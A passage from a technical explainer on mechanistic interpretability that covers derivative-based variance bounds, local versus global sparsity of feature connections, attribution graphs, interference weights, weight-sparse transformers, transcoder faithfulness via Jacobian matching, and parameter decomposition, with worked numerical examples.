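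Connections that are rarely on can look negligible on average. In the layer with a hundred switches, suppose that the signals are independent and uniform, and that each channel is on 1% of the time. Each signal then has a mean squared derivative of 0.01, and the bound limits its share of the output's variance to 1.2%. Roustant and colleagues mention 5% as an example of a cutoff below which one might ignore an input. That rule would drop all 100 signals if applied to each separately, although together they determine the output. Adding up the bounds first avoids this mistake, because they total more than 100%.

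The average usually comes from a sample, which may miss a rarely active neuron. Gründler and colleagues' method can instead compute certified limits on the integral of the squared derivative, but so far only for one or two inputs.

### When the data form separate clusters

The variance bound fails when an input's values fall into separate groups, because derivatives measured within the groups don't show how much the function changes between them. Roustant and colleagues give the example of an input spread evenly over the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3. A function can equal 0 on the first interval and 1 on the second, rising only in the gap. Its derivative is zero at every data point, but its variance is 0.25, so no constant can make the bound true.

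The saturating function from the start of this section behaves the same way. If half the inputs lie between −2.5 and −1.5 and half between 1.5 and 2.5, the derivative of $y$ is zero at every input. But $y$ is 0 in one group and 6 in the other, so its variance is 9.

A few data points in the gap make the bound valid again, but only with a much larger constant. In Roustant and colleagues' example, suppose that 1% of the data are spread evenly between 1 and 2, where the function rises from 0 to 1. The mean squared derivative is then 0.01 and the variance is still about 0.25, so the constant must be at least about 25. If all the data were spread evenly from 0 to 3, a constant of $9/\pi^2 \approx 0.91$ would be enough. Using that constant in the example would give a bound about 27 times smaller than the actual variance.

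TopK features have this kind of gap by construction, because their activations jump between zero and the cutoff. SAE features also tend to occur together, which violates the assumption of independence. A researcher can deal with the gap by treating the two groups separately. With the other inputs fixed, if a feature is on for a share $p$ of inputs, the output's variance is

$$p(1-p)\,(m_{\text{on}} - m_{\text{off}})^2 + p\,V_{\text{on}},$$

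where $m_{\text{on}}$ is the average output when the feature is on, $m_{\text{off}}$ is the output when it is zero, and $V_{\text{on}}$ is the variance while it is on. Derivatives can bound only $V_{\text{on}}$. The difference between the averages requires running the layer with the feature on and off. For the two groups of inputs to the saturating function, the same calculation gives $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 6^2 = 9$, the whole variance that the derivatives missed.

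## Combine many inputs into one global description

Two dictionaries of 32,000 features have 1.02 billion possible connections between them. A TopK rule with k = 32 leaves 1,024 of these active on any one token, but 10 million tokens contain 10.24 billion active connections, enough to cover every possible connection ten times.

Counting only the large entries still leaves a wide range. Suppose that 30 entries per token are large, roughly the upper limit estimated earlier for one layer of Pythia-70M. Ten million tokens then contain 300 million large entries. These might all belong to the same 30 connections, or to 300 million different ones, which would be 29% of everything possible. The count per token is 30 either way. In general, for $N$ tokens,

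$$\max_x |S(x)| \;\le\; \Big|\bigcup_x S(x)\Big| \;\le\; N \max_x |S(x)|,$$

so sparsity per token limits the total only to within a factor of $N$.

If each token drew its active pairs at random, a million tokens would cover 63% of the possible connections and 10 million would cover 99.995%. Related features tend to appear together in real text, so the list should grow more slowly. A researcher can measure its growth by counting the distinct large connections after 1 million tokens, 2 million tokens and so on. A count that levels off is evidence for one fixed list. By the Good–Turing estimate, if 15 million connections have appeared exactly once among 300 million large entries, about 15/300, or 5%, of the large entries on new text will belong to connections that aren't on the list yet.

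### What each way of averaging hides

A full list of every connection ever used may be too long to read, so researchers usually reduce each connection's values on many tokens to a single score. Four invented connections, measured on 1,000 tokens with a threshold of 0.01, show how much the choice of score matters:

| Derivative across the 1,000 tokens | In the union? | Frequency above threshold | Signed average | Average size |
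|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on every token | yes | 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 on half, −0.5 on the other half | yes | 100% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 on one token, 0 on the rest | yes | 0.1% | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 0.009 on every token | no | 0% | 0.009 | 0.009 |

Taking the union over inputs treats a connection that appears once the same as one that is always present. Counting how often each connection appears distinguishes the two but doesn't measure how far an entry exceeds the threshold. In the signed average, the connection whose sign changes cancels out. Averaging absolute values keeps that connection, but scores the connection that never reaches the threshold 18 times higher than the one that reaches 0.5 on a single token.

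The average also depends on which tokens it includes. Farnik and colleagues' table of average sizes covers only tokens on which both features were active. If two features are active together on 1% of tokens, averaging over all tokens would make their connection look a hundred times weaker.

Signed sums are popular because attributions are additive. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) trace features through image generators. Their graph for one image feature typically has about 10,000 nodes because the same feature appears at many positions. Summing each feature's attributions over positions shrinks the graph about tenfold and preserves the total attribution exactly, but they warn that it can hide cancellations between positions.

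None of these scores shows when a connection applies. For the layer with 100 switches, they would show a slight dependence on each of the 100 signals, but not the rule that $x_g$ matters only when $s_g$ is on.

### How much the list depends on the sample

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the effect of patching each connection between GPT-2 small's components varies across prompts in the name-completion task. The standard deviation of the exact effects was often about half the mean. With attribution patching, it often exceeded the mean.

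Some of this variation may come from gating. A connection with an effect of 1 on 80% of prompts and 0 on the rest has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4, half the mean. The additional variation under attribution patching is estimation error, and it makes averages less reliable. If the standard deviation doubles relative to the mean, a researcher needs four times as many prompts to estimate the mean with the same relative precision.

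Méloux and colleagues then repeated an integrated-gradients circuit search on altered data. They compared the resulting circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Across three models and three tasks, the average index was 0.790 for newly generated datasets and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts, but 0.561 for samples drawn with replacement from the same prompts. Such a sample contains about 63% of the distinct prompts, so it behaves like a smaller dataset. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.561 share about 72% of their connections. Circuits also varied more in Llama 3.2 1B than in GPT-2 small.

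The settings of the search can matter even more. In one task, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B must complete a year so that it is later than one given in the prompt. Two settings of the same method, which differed in how they combined prompts and what they patched in, returned circuits of 10 and 28 connections. The circuits shared only 3 connections (an index of 0.086). Their predictions disagreed with the full model's at almost the same rate, 20% and 19%, so there was no reason to prefer either circuit on accuracy.

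### Why attribution graphs are exact for one prompt

A network's weights do not vary with the sample, so a global description might start from them instead. Attribution graphs go part of the way, because they express every effect on a prompt as a product of an activation and a weight. Ameisen and colleagues achieve this by removing three sources of nonlinearity:

- They record the attention weights that the model computes on the prompt and keep them constant. Each attention head then only mixes the earlier tokens' vectors in fixed proportions and multiplies the result by a fixed matrix.
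- They keep the normalization denominators constant as well, so normalization becomes multiplication by a fixed number.
- They replace the MLPs with transcoder features and add the transcoder's error on this prompt as a constant, so the replacement reproduces the model's outputs exactly.

The only nonlinearity left is each feature's own activation threshold. Before that threshold, the score of a target feature $t$ is

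$$h_t = c_t + \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of source feature $s$, $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the paths from $s$ to $t$ through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, and $c_t$ collects the constants. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, built graphs of this kind for GPT-2 small and emphasized that they require no linear approximation. Mazur and colleagues state the condition precisely. Once the set of active features is fixed, the frozen model is an affine function, so it has no linearization error at all.

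The graph is exact for the frozen model, whose constants come from one prompt. Suppose a source feature reaches its target through an attention head. The fixed matrices along the path contribute a factor of 5, the head gives the source token a weight of 0.8, and normalization divides by 2, so the connection's weight is $w = 0.8 \times 5 / 2 = 2$. On another prompt, the head's weight is 0.1 and normalization divides by 4, so $w = 0.125$. The first prompt's graph therefore overstates this connection 16-fold on the second. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) freezes the same parts in models that also process images and describes the result as locally linear around one input.

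Freezing attention can also leave the most interesting step out of the graph. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction back to the earlier "Sally" but does not show that attention went there because "Sally" had followed "Aunt". The graph also omits inactive features, even when their suppression matters. For example, Ameisen and colleagues found features for declining to answer that other features suppress when the model recognizes a name.

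The published graphs are sparse partly because researchers prune them. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues' default settings typically cut the number of nodes tenfold and edges 500-fold, and the pruned graph explains about 20% less of the behavior. For one prompt about an acronym, the completeness score was 0.87 for a graph with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 nodes, and 0.58 with 27 nodes. Because the score falls steadily as the graph shrinks, researchers have to choose what size to use.

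### Testing the edges by ablation

To compare the graphs with the original model, Ameisen and colleagues first combined edges into a measure of total influence. They took the absolute value of every edge and scaled each node's incoming edges to add up to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, the summed strength of all paths between two nodes is an entry of

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

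They then ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and recorded how much the activations of later features changed. Influence and effect had a Spearman correlation (a correlation between rankings) of 0.72. Few pairs of features had high influence and no effect, or the reverse.

This supports using the graphs as rankings, but the test was lenient. The ablations kept attention at its original values, so they could not reveal effects that pass through changed attention. Influence has no sign, so the comparison ignored whether a feature went up or down. Ameisen and colleagues also acknowledge that such experiments are almost certain to confirm direct edges, because the intervention acts through the same fixed weights that define the edge. The test is therefore informative mainly about indirect effects.

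They also perturbed the frozen model and the original in the same way and compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. A cosine of 0.8 implies an error of at least $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$ even after the best rescaling, so most of the error at that layer was in the direction of the change rather than its size. The differences grew considerably over further layers.

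### Virtual weights and interference

One part of each edge needs no prompt. A feature writes its decoder directions into the residual stream, and a later feature reads the stream with its encoder direction. The strength of this direct path is

$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell} d_s^{\,\ell}\Big) \cdot e_t,$$

where $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is what source feature $s$ writes at layer $\ell$, $e_t$ is the encoder direction of target feature $t$, and the sum covers the layers between them. This is a virtual weight. It takes one value for every input, up to the normalization factor, so a table of virtual weights looks like the global description that averages over tokens can only approximate.

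The table is dense, however, even if the network uses few of its entries. Three features in a two-dimensional residual stream are spread furthest apart when they point 120° from each other, and even then the dot product between any two is −0.5. Each feature therefore affects the others, through connections that researchers call interference weights. In a larger space, the three features could be perpendicular and would not affect each other. But a real residual stream has at most thousands of dimensions and may carry millions of features, so almost every pair has some connection.

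Interference weights can be large. Ameisen and colleagues sampled 1,000 features from an 18-layer model and used about 150 million tokens to check which connections between them ever linked two features that were active together. A significant proportion never did, even among positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile. The researchers call this suggestive rather than conclusive, because a larger sample might include tokens that use those connections.

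One remedy multiplies each virtual weight by how often and how strongly its two features occur together. Ameisen and colleagues use two versions:

$$V^{\text{ERA}}_{st} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_t>0)\,a_s\big]\,V_{st}, \qquad V^{\text{TWERA}}_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st}.$$

ERA (expected residual attribution) is the average direct attribution over all tokens. Activations are never negative and the virtual weight $V_{st}$ never changes sign, so attributions can't cancel in this average. TWERA weights the average by the target's activation, which gives less importance to weak activations, which are often ambiguous. Suppose the source's activation is 4 when it is on and the target's is 3. The target is on for 1% of tokens, and both are on for 0.5%. ERA is then $0.005 \times 4 = 0.02$ times $V_{st}$, and TWERA is $0.06/0.03 = 2$ times $V_{st}$. If the features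 never occur together, both are zero.

Ranking one feature's connections by TWERA instead of the raw weight removed many unrelated ones. But how often features occur together can affect the ranking more than the weights do. With equal activation strengths, a virtual weight of 0.05 between features that always occur together has a TWERA of 0.2, while a virtual weight of 2 has a TWERA of only 0.08 if the source is active for 1% of the target's activations. Inhibition is a more serious problem. If a source feature reliably turns its target off, the two are never active together, so both formulas give the connection a score of zero even though it works as it should.

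Restricting the set of inputs avoids much of the interference. Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model 10,000 two-digit addition problems and kept only the 2,931 features that were active on at least 10 of them. Most of the virtual weights between these features made sense as steps in addition. This supports a readable global description for a stated range of inputs, which is easier to establish than one for all text.

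### A one-layer transformer written out in full

Nobody can check every virtual weight in a large model, so Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. It has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, 1,024 positions, four attention heads, a residual stream of 256 dimensions and no normalization. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and multiplied out the matrices along every path:

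| Virtual weights | Number (millions) |
|---|---|
| From input tokens and positions to next-token scores | 21.0 |
| From input tokens and positions to features | 21.0 |
| From features to next-token scores | 16.8 |
| From inputs to next-token scores, through each head | 83.9 |
| From inputs to features, through each head | 83.9 |
| Between pairs of inputs, which determine attention | 104.9 |

The total is about 331 million, more than 100 times the number of original parameters. The direct path from inputs to scores is the simplest example of the difference between local and global sparsity. At each point in a text, there is only one token and one position, so only 8,192 of the 21 million direct weights (0.04%) are in use. Over enough text, every token and position occurs, so all the direct weights are used.

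Turner and colleagues scored the weights in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much removing a weight would change the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. An earlier section noted that the gradient of the KL divergence is zero at the unmodified model, so they use the second-order term. For a weight $w$ that adds $sw$ to the score of token $j$, where $s$ is the strength of the source, it is

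$$\tfrac12\, w^2\; \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p_j (1 - p_j)\big],$$

with $p_j$ the probability that the model gives to token $j$. A weight of 3 toward a token with a probability of 0.00001 has an effectiveness of 0.000045 on inputs where $s = 1$. A weight of 1 toward a token with a probability of 0.3 has 0.105, more than 2,000 times as much.

Helpfulness is the average increase in the model's loss after removing the weight. For the same kind of weight it equals

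$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ln\!\big(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\big) + sw\,\mathbf{1}(j \text{ is the correct token})\big].$$

When $w$ is positive, the logarithm is negative, so a weight that raises the score of a token that is never correct can only be harmful.

The largest virtual weight in the direct path from the token "IN", which occurs in words such as "ACETYLCHOLINE", favors "utions" as the next token, a combination that never occurs in the training set. This weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN" because other paths outweigh it. Ranking the weights by effectiveness instead puts "T" first and "E" second, both plausible continuations in capital letters. But for a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest virtual weights were already helpful. The size of a virtual weight is therefore sometimes a good guide, but not a reliable one.

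In each of the six groups, almost all of the most effective weights were helpful, and the best were at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight. Among less effective weights, helpful and harmful ones were mixed, so effectiveness alone couldn't separate them. Effectiveness varied continuously over about ten orders of magnitude, with no gap to suggest a natural cutoff.

### Helpful weights outnumber the original parameters

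Turner and colleagues then removed the least effective weights and measured the loss on new text. The full model's loss was 3.38 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms).

| Share removed | Weights left (millions) | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 | 0.01 |
| 85% | 50 | 0.07 |

An increase of 0.07 nats means the probability of the correct token typically falls by about 7%. Keeping only 1% of the weights, about as many as the original model has parameters, significantly damaged the predictions.

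A better ranking probably wouldn't help much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, though most of these help very little. Turner and colleagues estimated that preserving 90% of the total helpfulness takes about 2.43% of the weights (about 8 million), and preserving 99% takes 13.6% (about 45 million). Both counts are well above 2.9 million.

These estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) points out that weights may interact when many are removed together, so it trains a ranking on joint removals. In a toy model with a 128 × 128 table of virtual weights, one version of this method removed enough interference to bring the loss below the original model's. Turner and colleagues' joint removals suggest that the one-layer transformer is harder to reduce, although they used a simpler ranking.

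A network with few parameters can have tens of millions of useful weights between its features. Two matrices with about 2.4 million entries in total determine all 21 million direct weights from inputs to scores, and almost all of those weights can be nonzero.

The result shows that this transformer is not globally sparse when described in terms of tokens and these transcoder features. Other units might give a shorter description. For example, if 1,000 tokens that end words each raise the scores of 1,000 tokens that begin words, describing this token by token takes a million connections. With one feature for "a word has just ended" and another for "a new word begins", it takes one connection between the features and 2,000 between the features and their tokens. Turner and colleagues suggest looking for units of this kind, since removing interference was not enough. Some of their transcoder's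 features also mixed several meanings, so part of the density may come from the transcoder.

### Making the connections sparse during training

Another approach is to limit the number of connections while training. A sparsely connected cross-layer transcoder learns a mask $M$ of zeros and ones along with its features, and uses

$$\tilde V = M \odot V$$

in place of the full virtual weights $V$, where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The mask is the same for every input, so each feature depends on one short list of earlier features and nobody has to choose a threshold afterward. The mask is expensive to store, because two dictionaries of 32,768 features need one with about 1.07 billion entries. The attention weights still come from the original model, so their computation remains outside the sparse description. An early attempt on Pythia-70M was inconclusive, because many features stopped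 activating altogether. And a mask makes only the replacement sparse, while *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model that such replacements can turn a chain of steps into a sum of single steps.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, made the language model itself sparse. They trained it on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about 1 in 1,000 weights remained. A zero weight is zero for every input, so the connection is also absent on inputs nobody has tested. In a post of the same title announcing the work, leogao (2025) describes the circuits as "global rather than datapoint dependent".

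To measure the benefit, they took 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, and searched for the smallest part of the model that could do each one. They fixed everything outside that part at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same overall loss. Closing a string took two neurons and two attention channels. These four components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the task uses 9 of them.

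A circuit of this size can predict a model's behavior on inputs other than those used to find the circuit. One model tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole context. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a longer list would dilute the average, and the model did fail to close longer lists correctly. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

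A post titled *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* compares weight sparsity with Jacobian SAEs. Weight sparsity guarantees that the interactions are sparse and free of interference, but weight-sparse models take a great deal of compute to train. Gao and colleagues think these models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones, and they have not kept circuits interpretable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. To interpret an existing dense model, they train a sparse one alongside it, with linear maps that translate between the two at each layer, but their results with this method are preliminary.

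### Can people describe the weights that remain?

A short list of connections is more useful if each one has a description that holds across inputs. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested such descriptions one weight at a time in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They removed a weight, found the tokens whose predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a short Python function that identifies such tokens. Then they restored the weight only where the function returned true, and separately only where it returned false.

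Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.001. If restoring it only at tokens where the function is true reduces the increase to 0.0001, the function recovers 90% of the effect. If restoring it only at tokens where the function is false reduces the increase to 0.0008, those tokens account for 20%. The function's score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, or 0.8, which passes the threshold of 0.75. A function that is true for more than half of all tokens fails automatically.

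Their abstract reports that 12 to 31% of the weights in sparse transformers have a single short description of this kind. The rate depends on how strict the test is:

| Model | Same text | New text | Reliable across ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
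| Pythia-70M | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These percentages cover only nonzero weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also conclude that the great majority of all parameters in the sparse models have explanations, but that is mostly because a zero weight needs no explanation. If 99% of a model's weights are zero, explaining 15% of the rest raises the explained share only from 99% to 99.15%.

Unlike an average over tokens, the descriptions give the condition under which a connection matters. One neuron that responds to numbers has nine nonzero input weights, and the method gave them separate conditions, such as one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. But the functions don't describe what a weight computes, and most of them look at only a single token. The low rates may partly reflect that limit, because a condition such as "inside a quotation that opened long ago" is hard to write as a short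 test on nearby tokens.

The two models trained on simple stories come from *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026), which replicates Gao and colleagues' main results. It also presents evidence that the small circuits found by pruning do not match the computations the sparse models perform.

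## Check that the sparse description matches the network's own mechanism

A sparse replacement for part of a network can match the original's outputs on the data and still compute them in another way, just as two sorting programs can return the same list after comparing its entries in different orders. Researchers call a replacement mechanistically faithful if it uses the same steps as the original. Olah (2025) points out in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that a transcoder has limited room to be unfaithful, since it replaces one layer with one nonlinear step and then has to match that layer's true output. But Olah's preliminary experiment on a toy layer shows that a transcoder can still be unfaithful.

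### One repeated data point

The layer returns the absolute value of each of its inputs, which takes two ReLU neurons per input:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

Each input is either 0 or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such data finds almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made 5% of the training data copies of a single point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, and the transcoder learned an additional feature that contributes

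$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p\cdot x - b).$$

This feature detects $p$ and outputs $p$. The original layer has nothing like it, so the transcoder has memorized a data point that the layer did not. The features for the first three inputs also changed so that they no longer activate on $p$.

The sparsity penalty causes this. The faithful solution needs three active features on $p$, but the memorizing feature can reconstruct $p$ alone. If every decoder direction has length 1, the activations add up to 3 in the faithful solution and $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$ with the memorizing feature. Olah found that memorization depended on the product of the penalty's strength and the share of the data that repeats.

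The problem barely shows up in reconstruction error. With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, for example, the feature's output on $p$ is exactly right. On other data, the feature is active only if the first three inputs add up to more than 2, which requires all three to be present and large.

The Jacobian at $p$ does reveal it. For the first three inputs and outputs (the others are at the corner of the absolute value function, where the derivative does not exist), the two Jacobians are

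$$J_{\text{layer}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The layer's Jacobian is diagonal because each output depends only on its own input. In the transcoder, every output appears to depend on all three inputs. If $x_1$ falls from 1 to 0.9, the layer's outputs become $(0.9, 1, 1)$, while the memorizing feature gives $(0.9, 0.9, 0.9)$. Training for fewer active features has reduced them from three to one but increased the input-output connections from three to nine.

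### Matching the Jacobian

Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, adds the squared difference between the two Jacobians to the training loss. Computing both matrices for every data point would take far too long, but their difference can be estimated from its effect on random vectors:

$$\|J_{\text{layer}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\|_F^2 = K\,\mathbb{E}_v \|J_{\text{layer}}v - J_{\text{transcoder}}v\|^2.$$

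The left side is the sum of the squared differences between entries. On the right, $v$ is a random vector of length 1 and $K$ is the number of inputs. Computing the product of a Jacobian and one vector takes about one pass through the layer and doesn't require the full matrix.

In the example above, six entries differ by 1, so the left side is 6. If the entries of $v$ are $\pm 1/\sqrt{3}$, the right side is 12 when all the signs agree, which happens a quarter of the time, and 4 otherwise. Its average is $0.25 \times 12 + 0.75 \times 4 = 6$. A single vector gives a noisy estimate, but the noise averages out during training.

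With this penalty, the transcoder no longer learned the memorizing feature. The features for the first three inputs still pointed in slightly wrong directions.

A transcoder could also lower the Jacobian penalty without becoming faithful. The function $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 0.99)$ has a slope of 1 at $x_1 = 1$, but its value there is only 0.01. A few such features could correct the Jacobian at $p$ while the memorizing feature still produced the output, and they would barely increase a penalty on the sum of activations. Researchers who study adversarial attacks on image classifiers call this problem gradient masking. Penalizing the number of active features instead removes the advantage. Each active feature adds a matrix of rank 1 to the Jacobian, and the true Jacobian has rank 3, so matching it takes at least three active features, as many as the faithful solution uses. Olah's sparsity penalty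 is closer to such a count than the usual sum is, and this helped significantly.

An exact match may not be desirable in a real network. Suppose a feature is spread over 10 neurons, each of which also helps represent other things. When only this feature is active, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large singular value for the feature and nine small ones from the neurons' other roles. A replacement that models only the feature would omit those nine. If the large value is 1 and the others are 0.2, the cosine similarity between the two Jacobians is $1/\sqrt{1.36} \approx 0.86$. If the others are 0.5, the similarity falls to 0.55, even though the replacement describes the active feature perfectly.

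### What the Jacobian at many inputs determines

Olah also gives a reason why Jacobians are the right thing to compare for a single layer. Reading the weights directly is awkward because different weights can implement the same layer. For example, reordering the neurons, or doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights, changes neither the layer's outputs nor its Jacobian. At each input, the Jacobian is the sum of each active neuron's outgoing weights times its incoming weights, and comparing Jacobians across inputs shows which neurons are active together.

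The small layer from the first section shows how much this determines. Neuron 1 alone is on at $(1,1)$, and both neurons are on at $(1,4)$. Subtracting one Jacobian from the other gives

$$J_{(1,4)} - J_{(1,1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The column contains neuron 2's output weights, and the row contains its input weights, up to the rescaling that makes no difference. $J_{(1,1)}$ gives neuron 1's weights in the same way. The line along which the Jacobian changes, $x_1 + x_2 = 3$, gives neuron 2's bias.

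The Jacobian at $(1,4)$ alone could not have identified the neurons. It would be the same if one neuron read only $x_1$, with weights 4 and −1 into the outputs, and another read only $x_2$, with weights 2 and 1. Many mechanisms can produce the same Jacobian at one input, but the Jacobian as a function of the input can identify the neurons.

This works only if the data reach both sides of each neuron's threshold. If a neuron is on for every input in the data, or two neurons always switch together, we cannot separate their terms. The argument also applies only to a single layer, because the Jacobian across two layers is the product of the layers' Jacobians, and different pairs of matrices can have the same product.

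### Transcoder features that resemble neurons

In the earlier comparison of Jacobians for Gemma 3 4B, nearly all of the limited agreement between the transcoder and the MLP came from features that copy single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski call these neuron features, meaning features whose encoder and decoder directions both have a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with the directions of the same neuron.

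Neuron features account for a larger share of activations than of the dictionary. About two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 1B, they make up 5.9% of the dictionary and 57.9% of all feature activations. In Gemma 3 27B, the figures are 37.1% and 82.8%. At that depth, neuron features make up more than half of activations in most of the 13 transcoders, although they are rare in early layers.

These features match a mechanism the network uses. Other researchers had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one MLP layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found the matching features in transcoders for that layer, and removing those features' contributions lowered the model's accuracy at addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

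The finding is good evidence that this part of a transcoder reflects the MLP's own mechanism. It is much weaker evidence about the remaining features. A feature that combines several neurons may be a real part of the computation. For the color red, the transcoder's features combined two to four neurons that each also respond to other things. Transcoders also capture some concepts that no neuron isolates. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The feature responded most strongly to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the neuron almost never did. But the MLP might not use such a feature, even if it describes the layer's output well.

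Comparing training runs also doesn't show whether the sparse description matches the network's own mechanism. In transcoders with 32,000 features, 78% of the features that reappeared with a different random seed were neuron features. With a million features, 48% were, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not characterize the rest.

In another experiment, Shabalin and Piotrowski started each encoder direction at a neuron's direction instead of a random one. The share of features that resembled a neuron (an encoder similarity above 0.5) rose from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss, but faster. Two transcoders can therefore be equally accurate and have very different features, so a low training loss is little evidence that a transcoder matches the network's mechanism. Comparing Jacobians tests faithfulness to the MLP more directly, but it uses derivatives at one input at a time, and Shabalin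 and Piotrowski note that they did not evaluate faithfulness under interventions.

Even a perfect copy of a neuron accounts only for what happens inside the neuron's layer. Its connections to features in other layers still depend on virtual weights, most of which may be interference.

### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

A transcoder can contain a step that the original network doesn't perform, because it is a new network with its own weights. Parameter decomposition instead splits up the original network's own weights. It treats them as one long vector $\theta$ and searches for vectors $P_1, \ldots, P_C$, the parameter components, that add up to $\theta$. Each component should be simple, and the network should need only a few of them on any one input.

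Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, used derivatives to decide which components an input needs. Their attribution-based method scores a component by

$$A_c(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{o=1}^{d}\big(\nabla_\theta f_o(x)\cdot P_c\big)^2},$$

where $f_o$ is one of the network's $d$ outputs. The dot product is a linear estimate of how much that output would change if someone removed the component. The method keeps the components with the highest scores, runs the network with only their sum as its weights, and trains them to reproduce the original output. Other loss terms make the components add up to $\theta$ and keep their rank low.

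In a toy network that represents 40 features in 10 dimensions, each feature uses one column of the weight matrix, so the correct components are known. The method recovered the columns' directions almost perfectly (mean cosine similarity 0.996), but the recovered columns were about 6% too short. It was also slow and sensitive to its settings. Each component took as much memory as the whole network, and the researcher had to guess how many components an input needs.

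Braun and colleagues identify saturation as a weakness of the scores. For example, if both weights in the saturating function $\min(1, w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)$ equal 1 and each has its own component, both scores are zero at the input $(1,1)$, so the method has no basis for choosing either component.

They also explain why it is not enough for the chosen components to reproduce the output. Suppose someone makes up several unrelated networks that each do one of the original network's tasks, and calls their weight vectors $P_1$ to $P_{C-1}$. If the last component is $\theta$ minus the sum of the others, the components sum to the original weights $\theta$, and each task needs only one component. But these made-up networks have nothing to do with how the original network works.

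Braun and colleagues define an unused component more strictly. Removing any combination of the unused components, completely or in part, must leave the output unchanged. The fake decomposition fails this test because its made-up networks interfere with one another when some of them are present without the last component to cancel them. Checking every combination is impossible, so they used gradient scores as a stand-in.

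### Random partial ablations

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, dropped the gradient scores and tested combinations directly. They split each weight matrix into subcomponents of rank 1, which take much less memory than complete parameter vectors. Small trained networks predict the causal importance $g$ of each subcomponent on each input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). The method then multiplies every subcomponent by

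$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r, \qquad r \text{ random between 0 and 1},$$

and trains the network with these altered weights to give the original output. A penalty on $|g|^p$, summed over the subcomponents, pushes the predicted importances down. A subcomponent can only have a low importance if the output survives its removal by random amounts, in random combinations with the others.

These ablations test large changes to several parts at once, whereas a derivative tests only an infinitesimal change to one part. In the saturating function, the altered output is $\min(1, m_1 + m_2)$. If both importances are 0, the two multipliers add up to less than 1 half of the time, and the output is then too low. Training therefore detects an error even though both gradient scores were zero. The error disappears once $g_1 + g_2 \ge 1$. With $p$ below 1, the settings that remove the error with the lowest penalty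 have one importance at 1 and the other at 0, so the method would report that one of the inputs matters and leave out its equally good backup.

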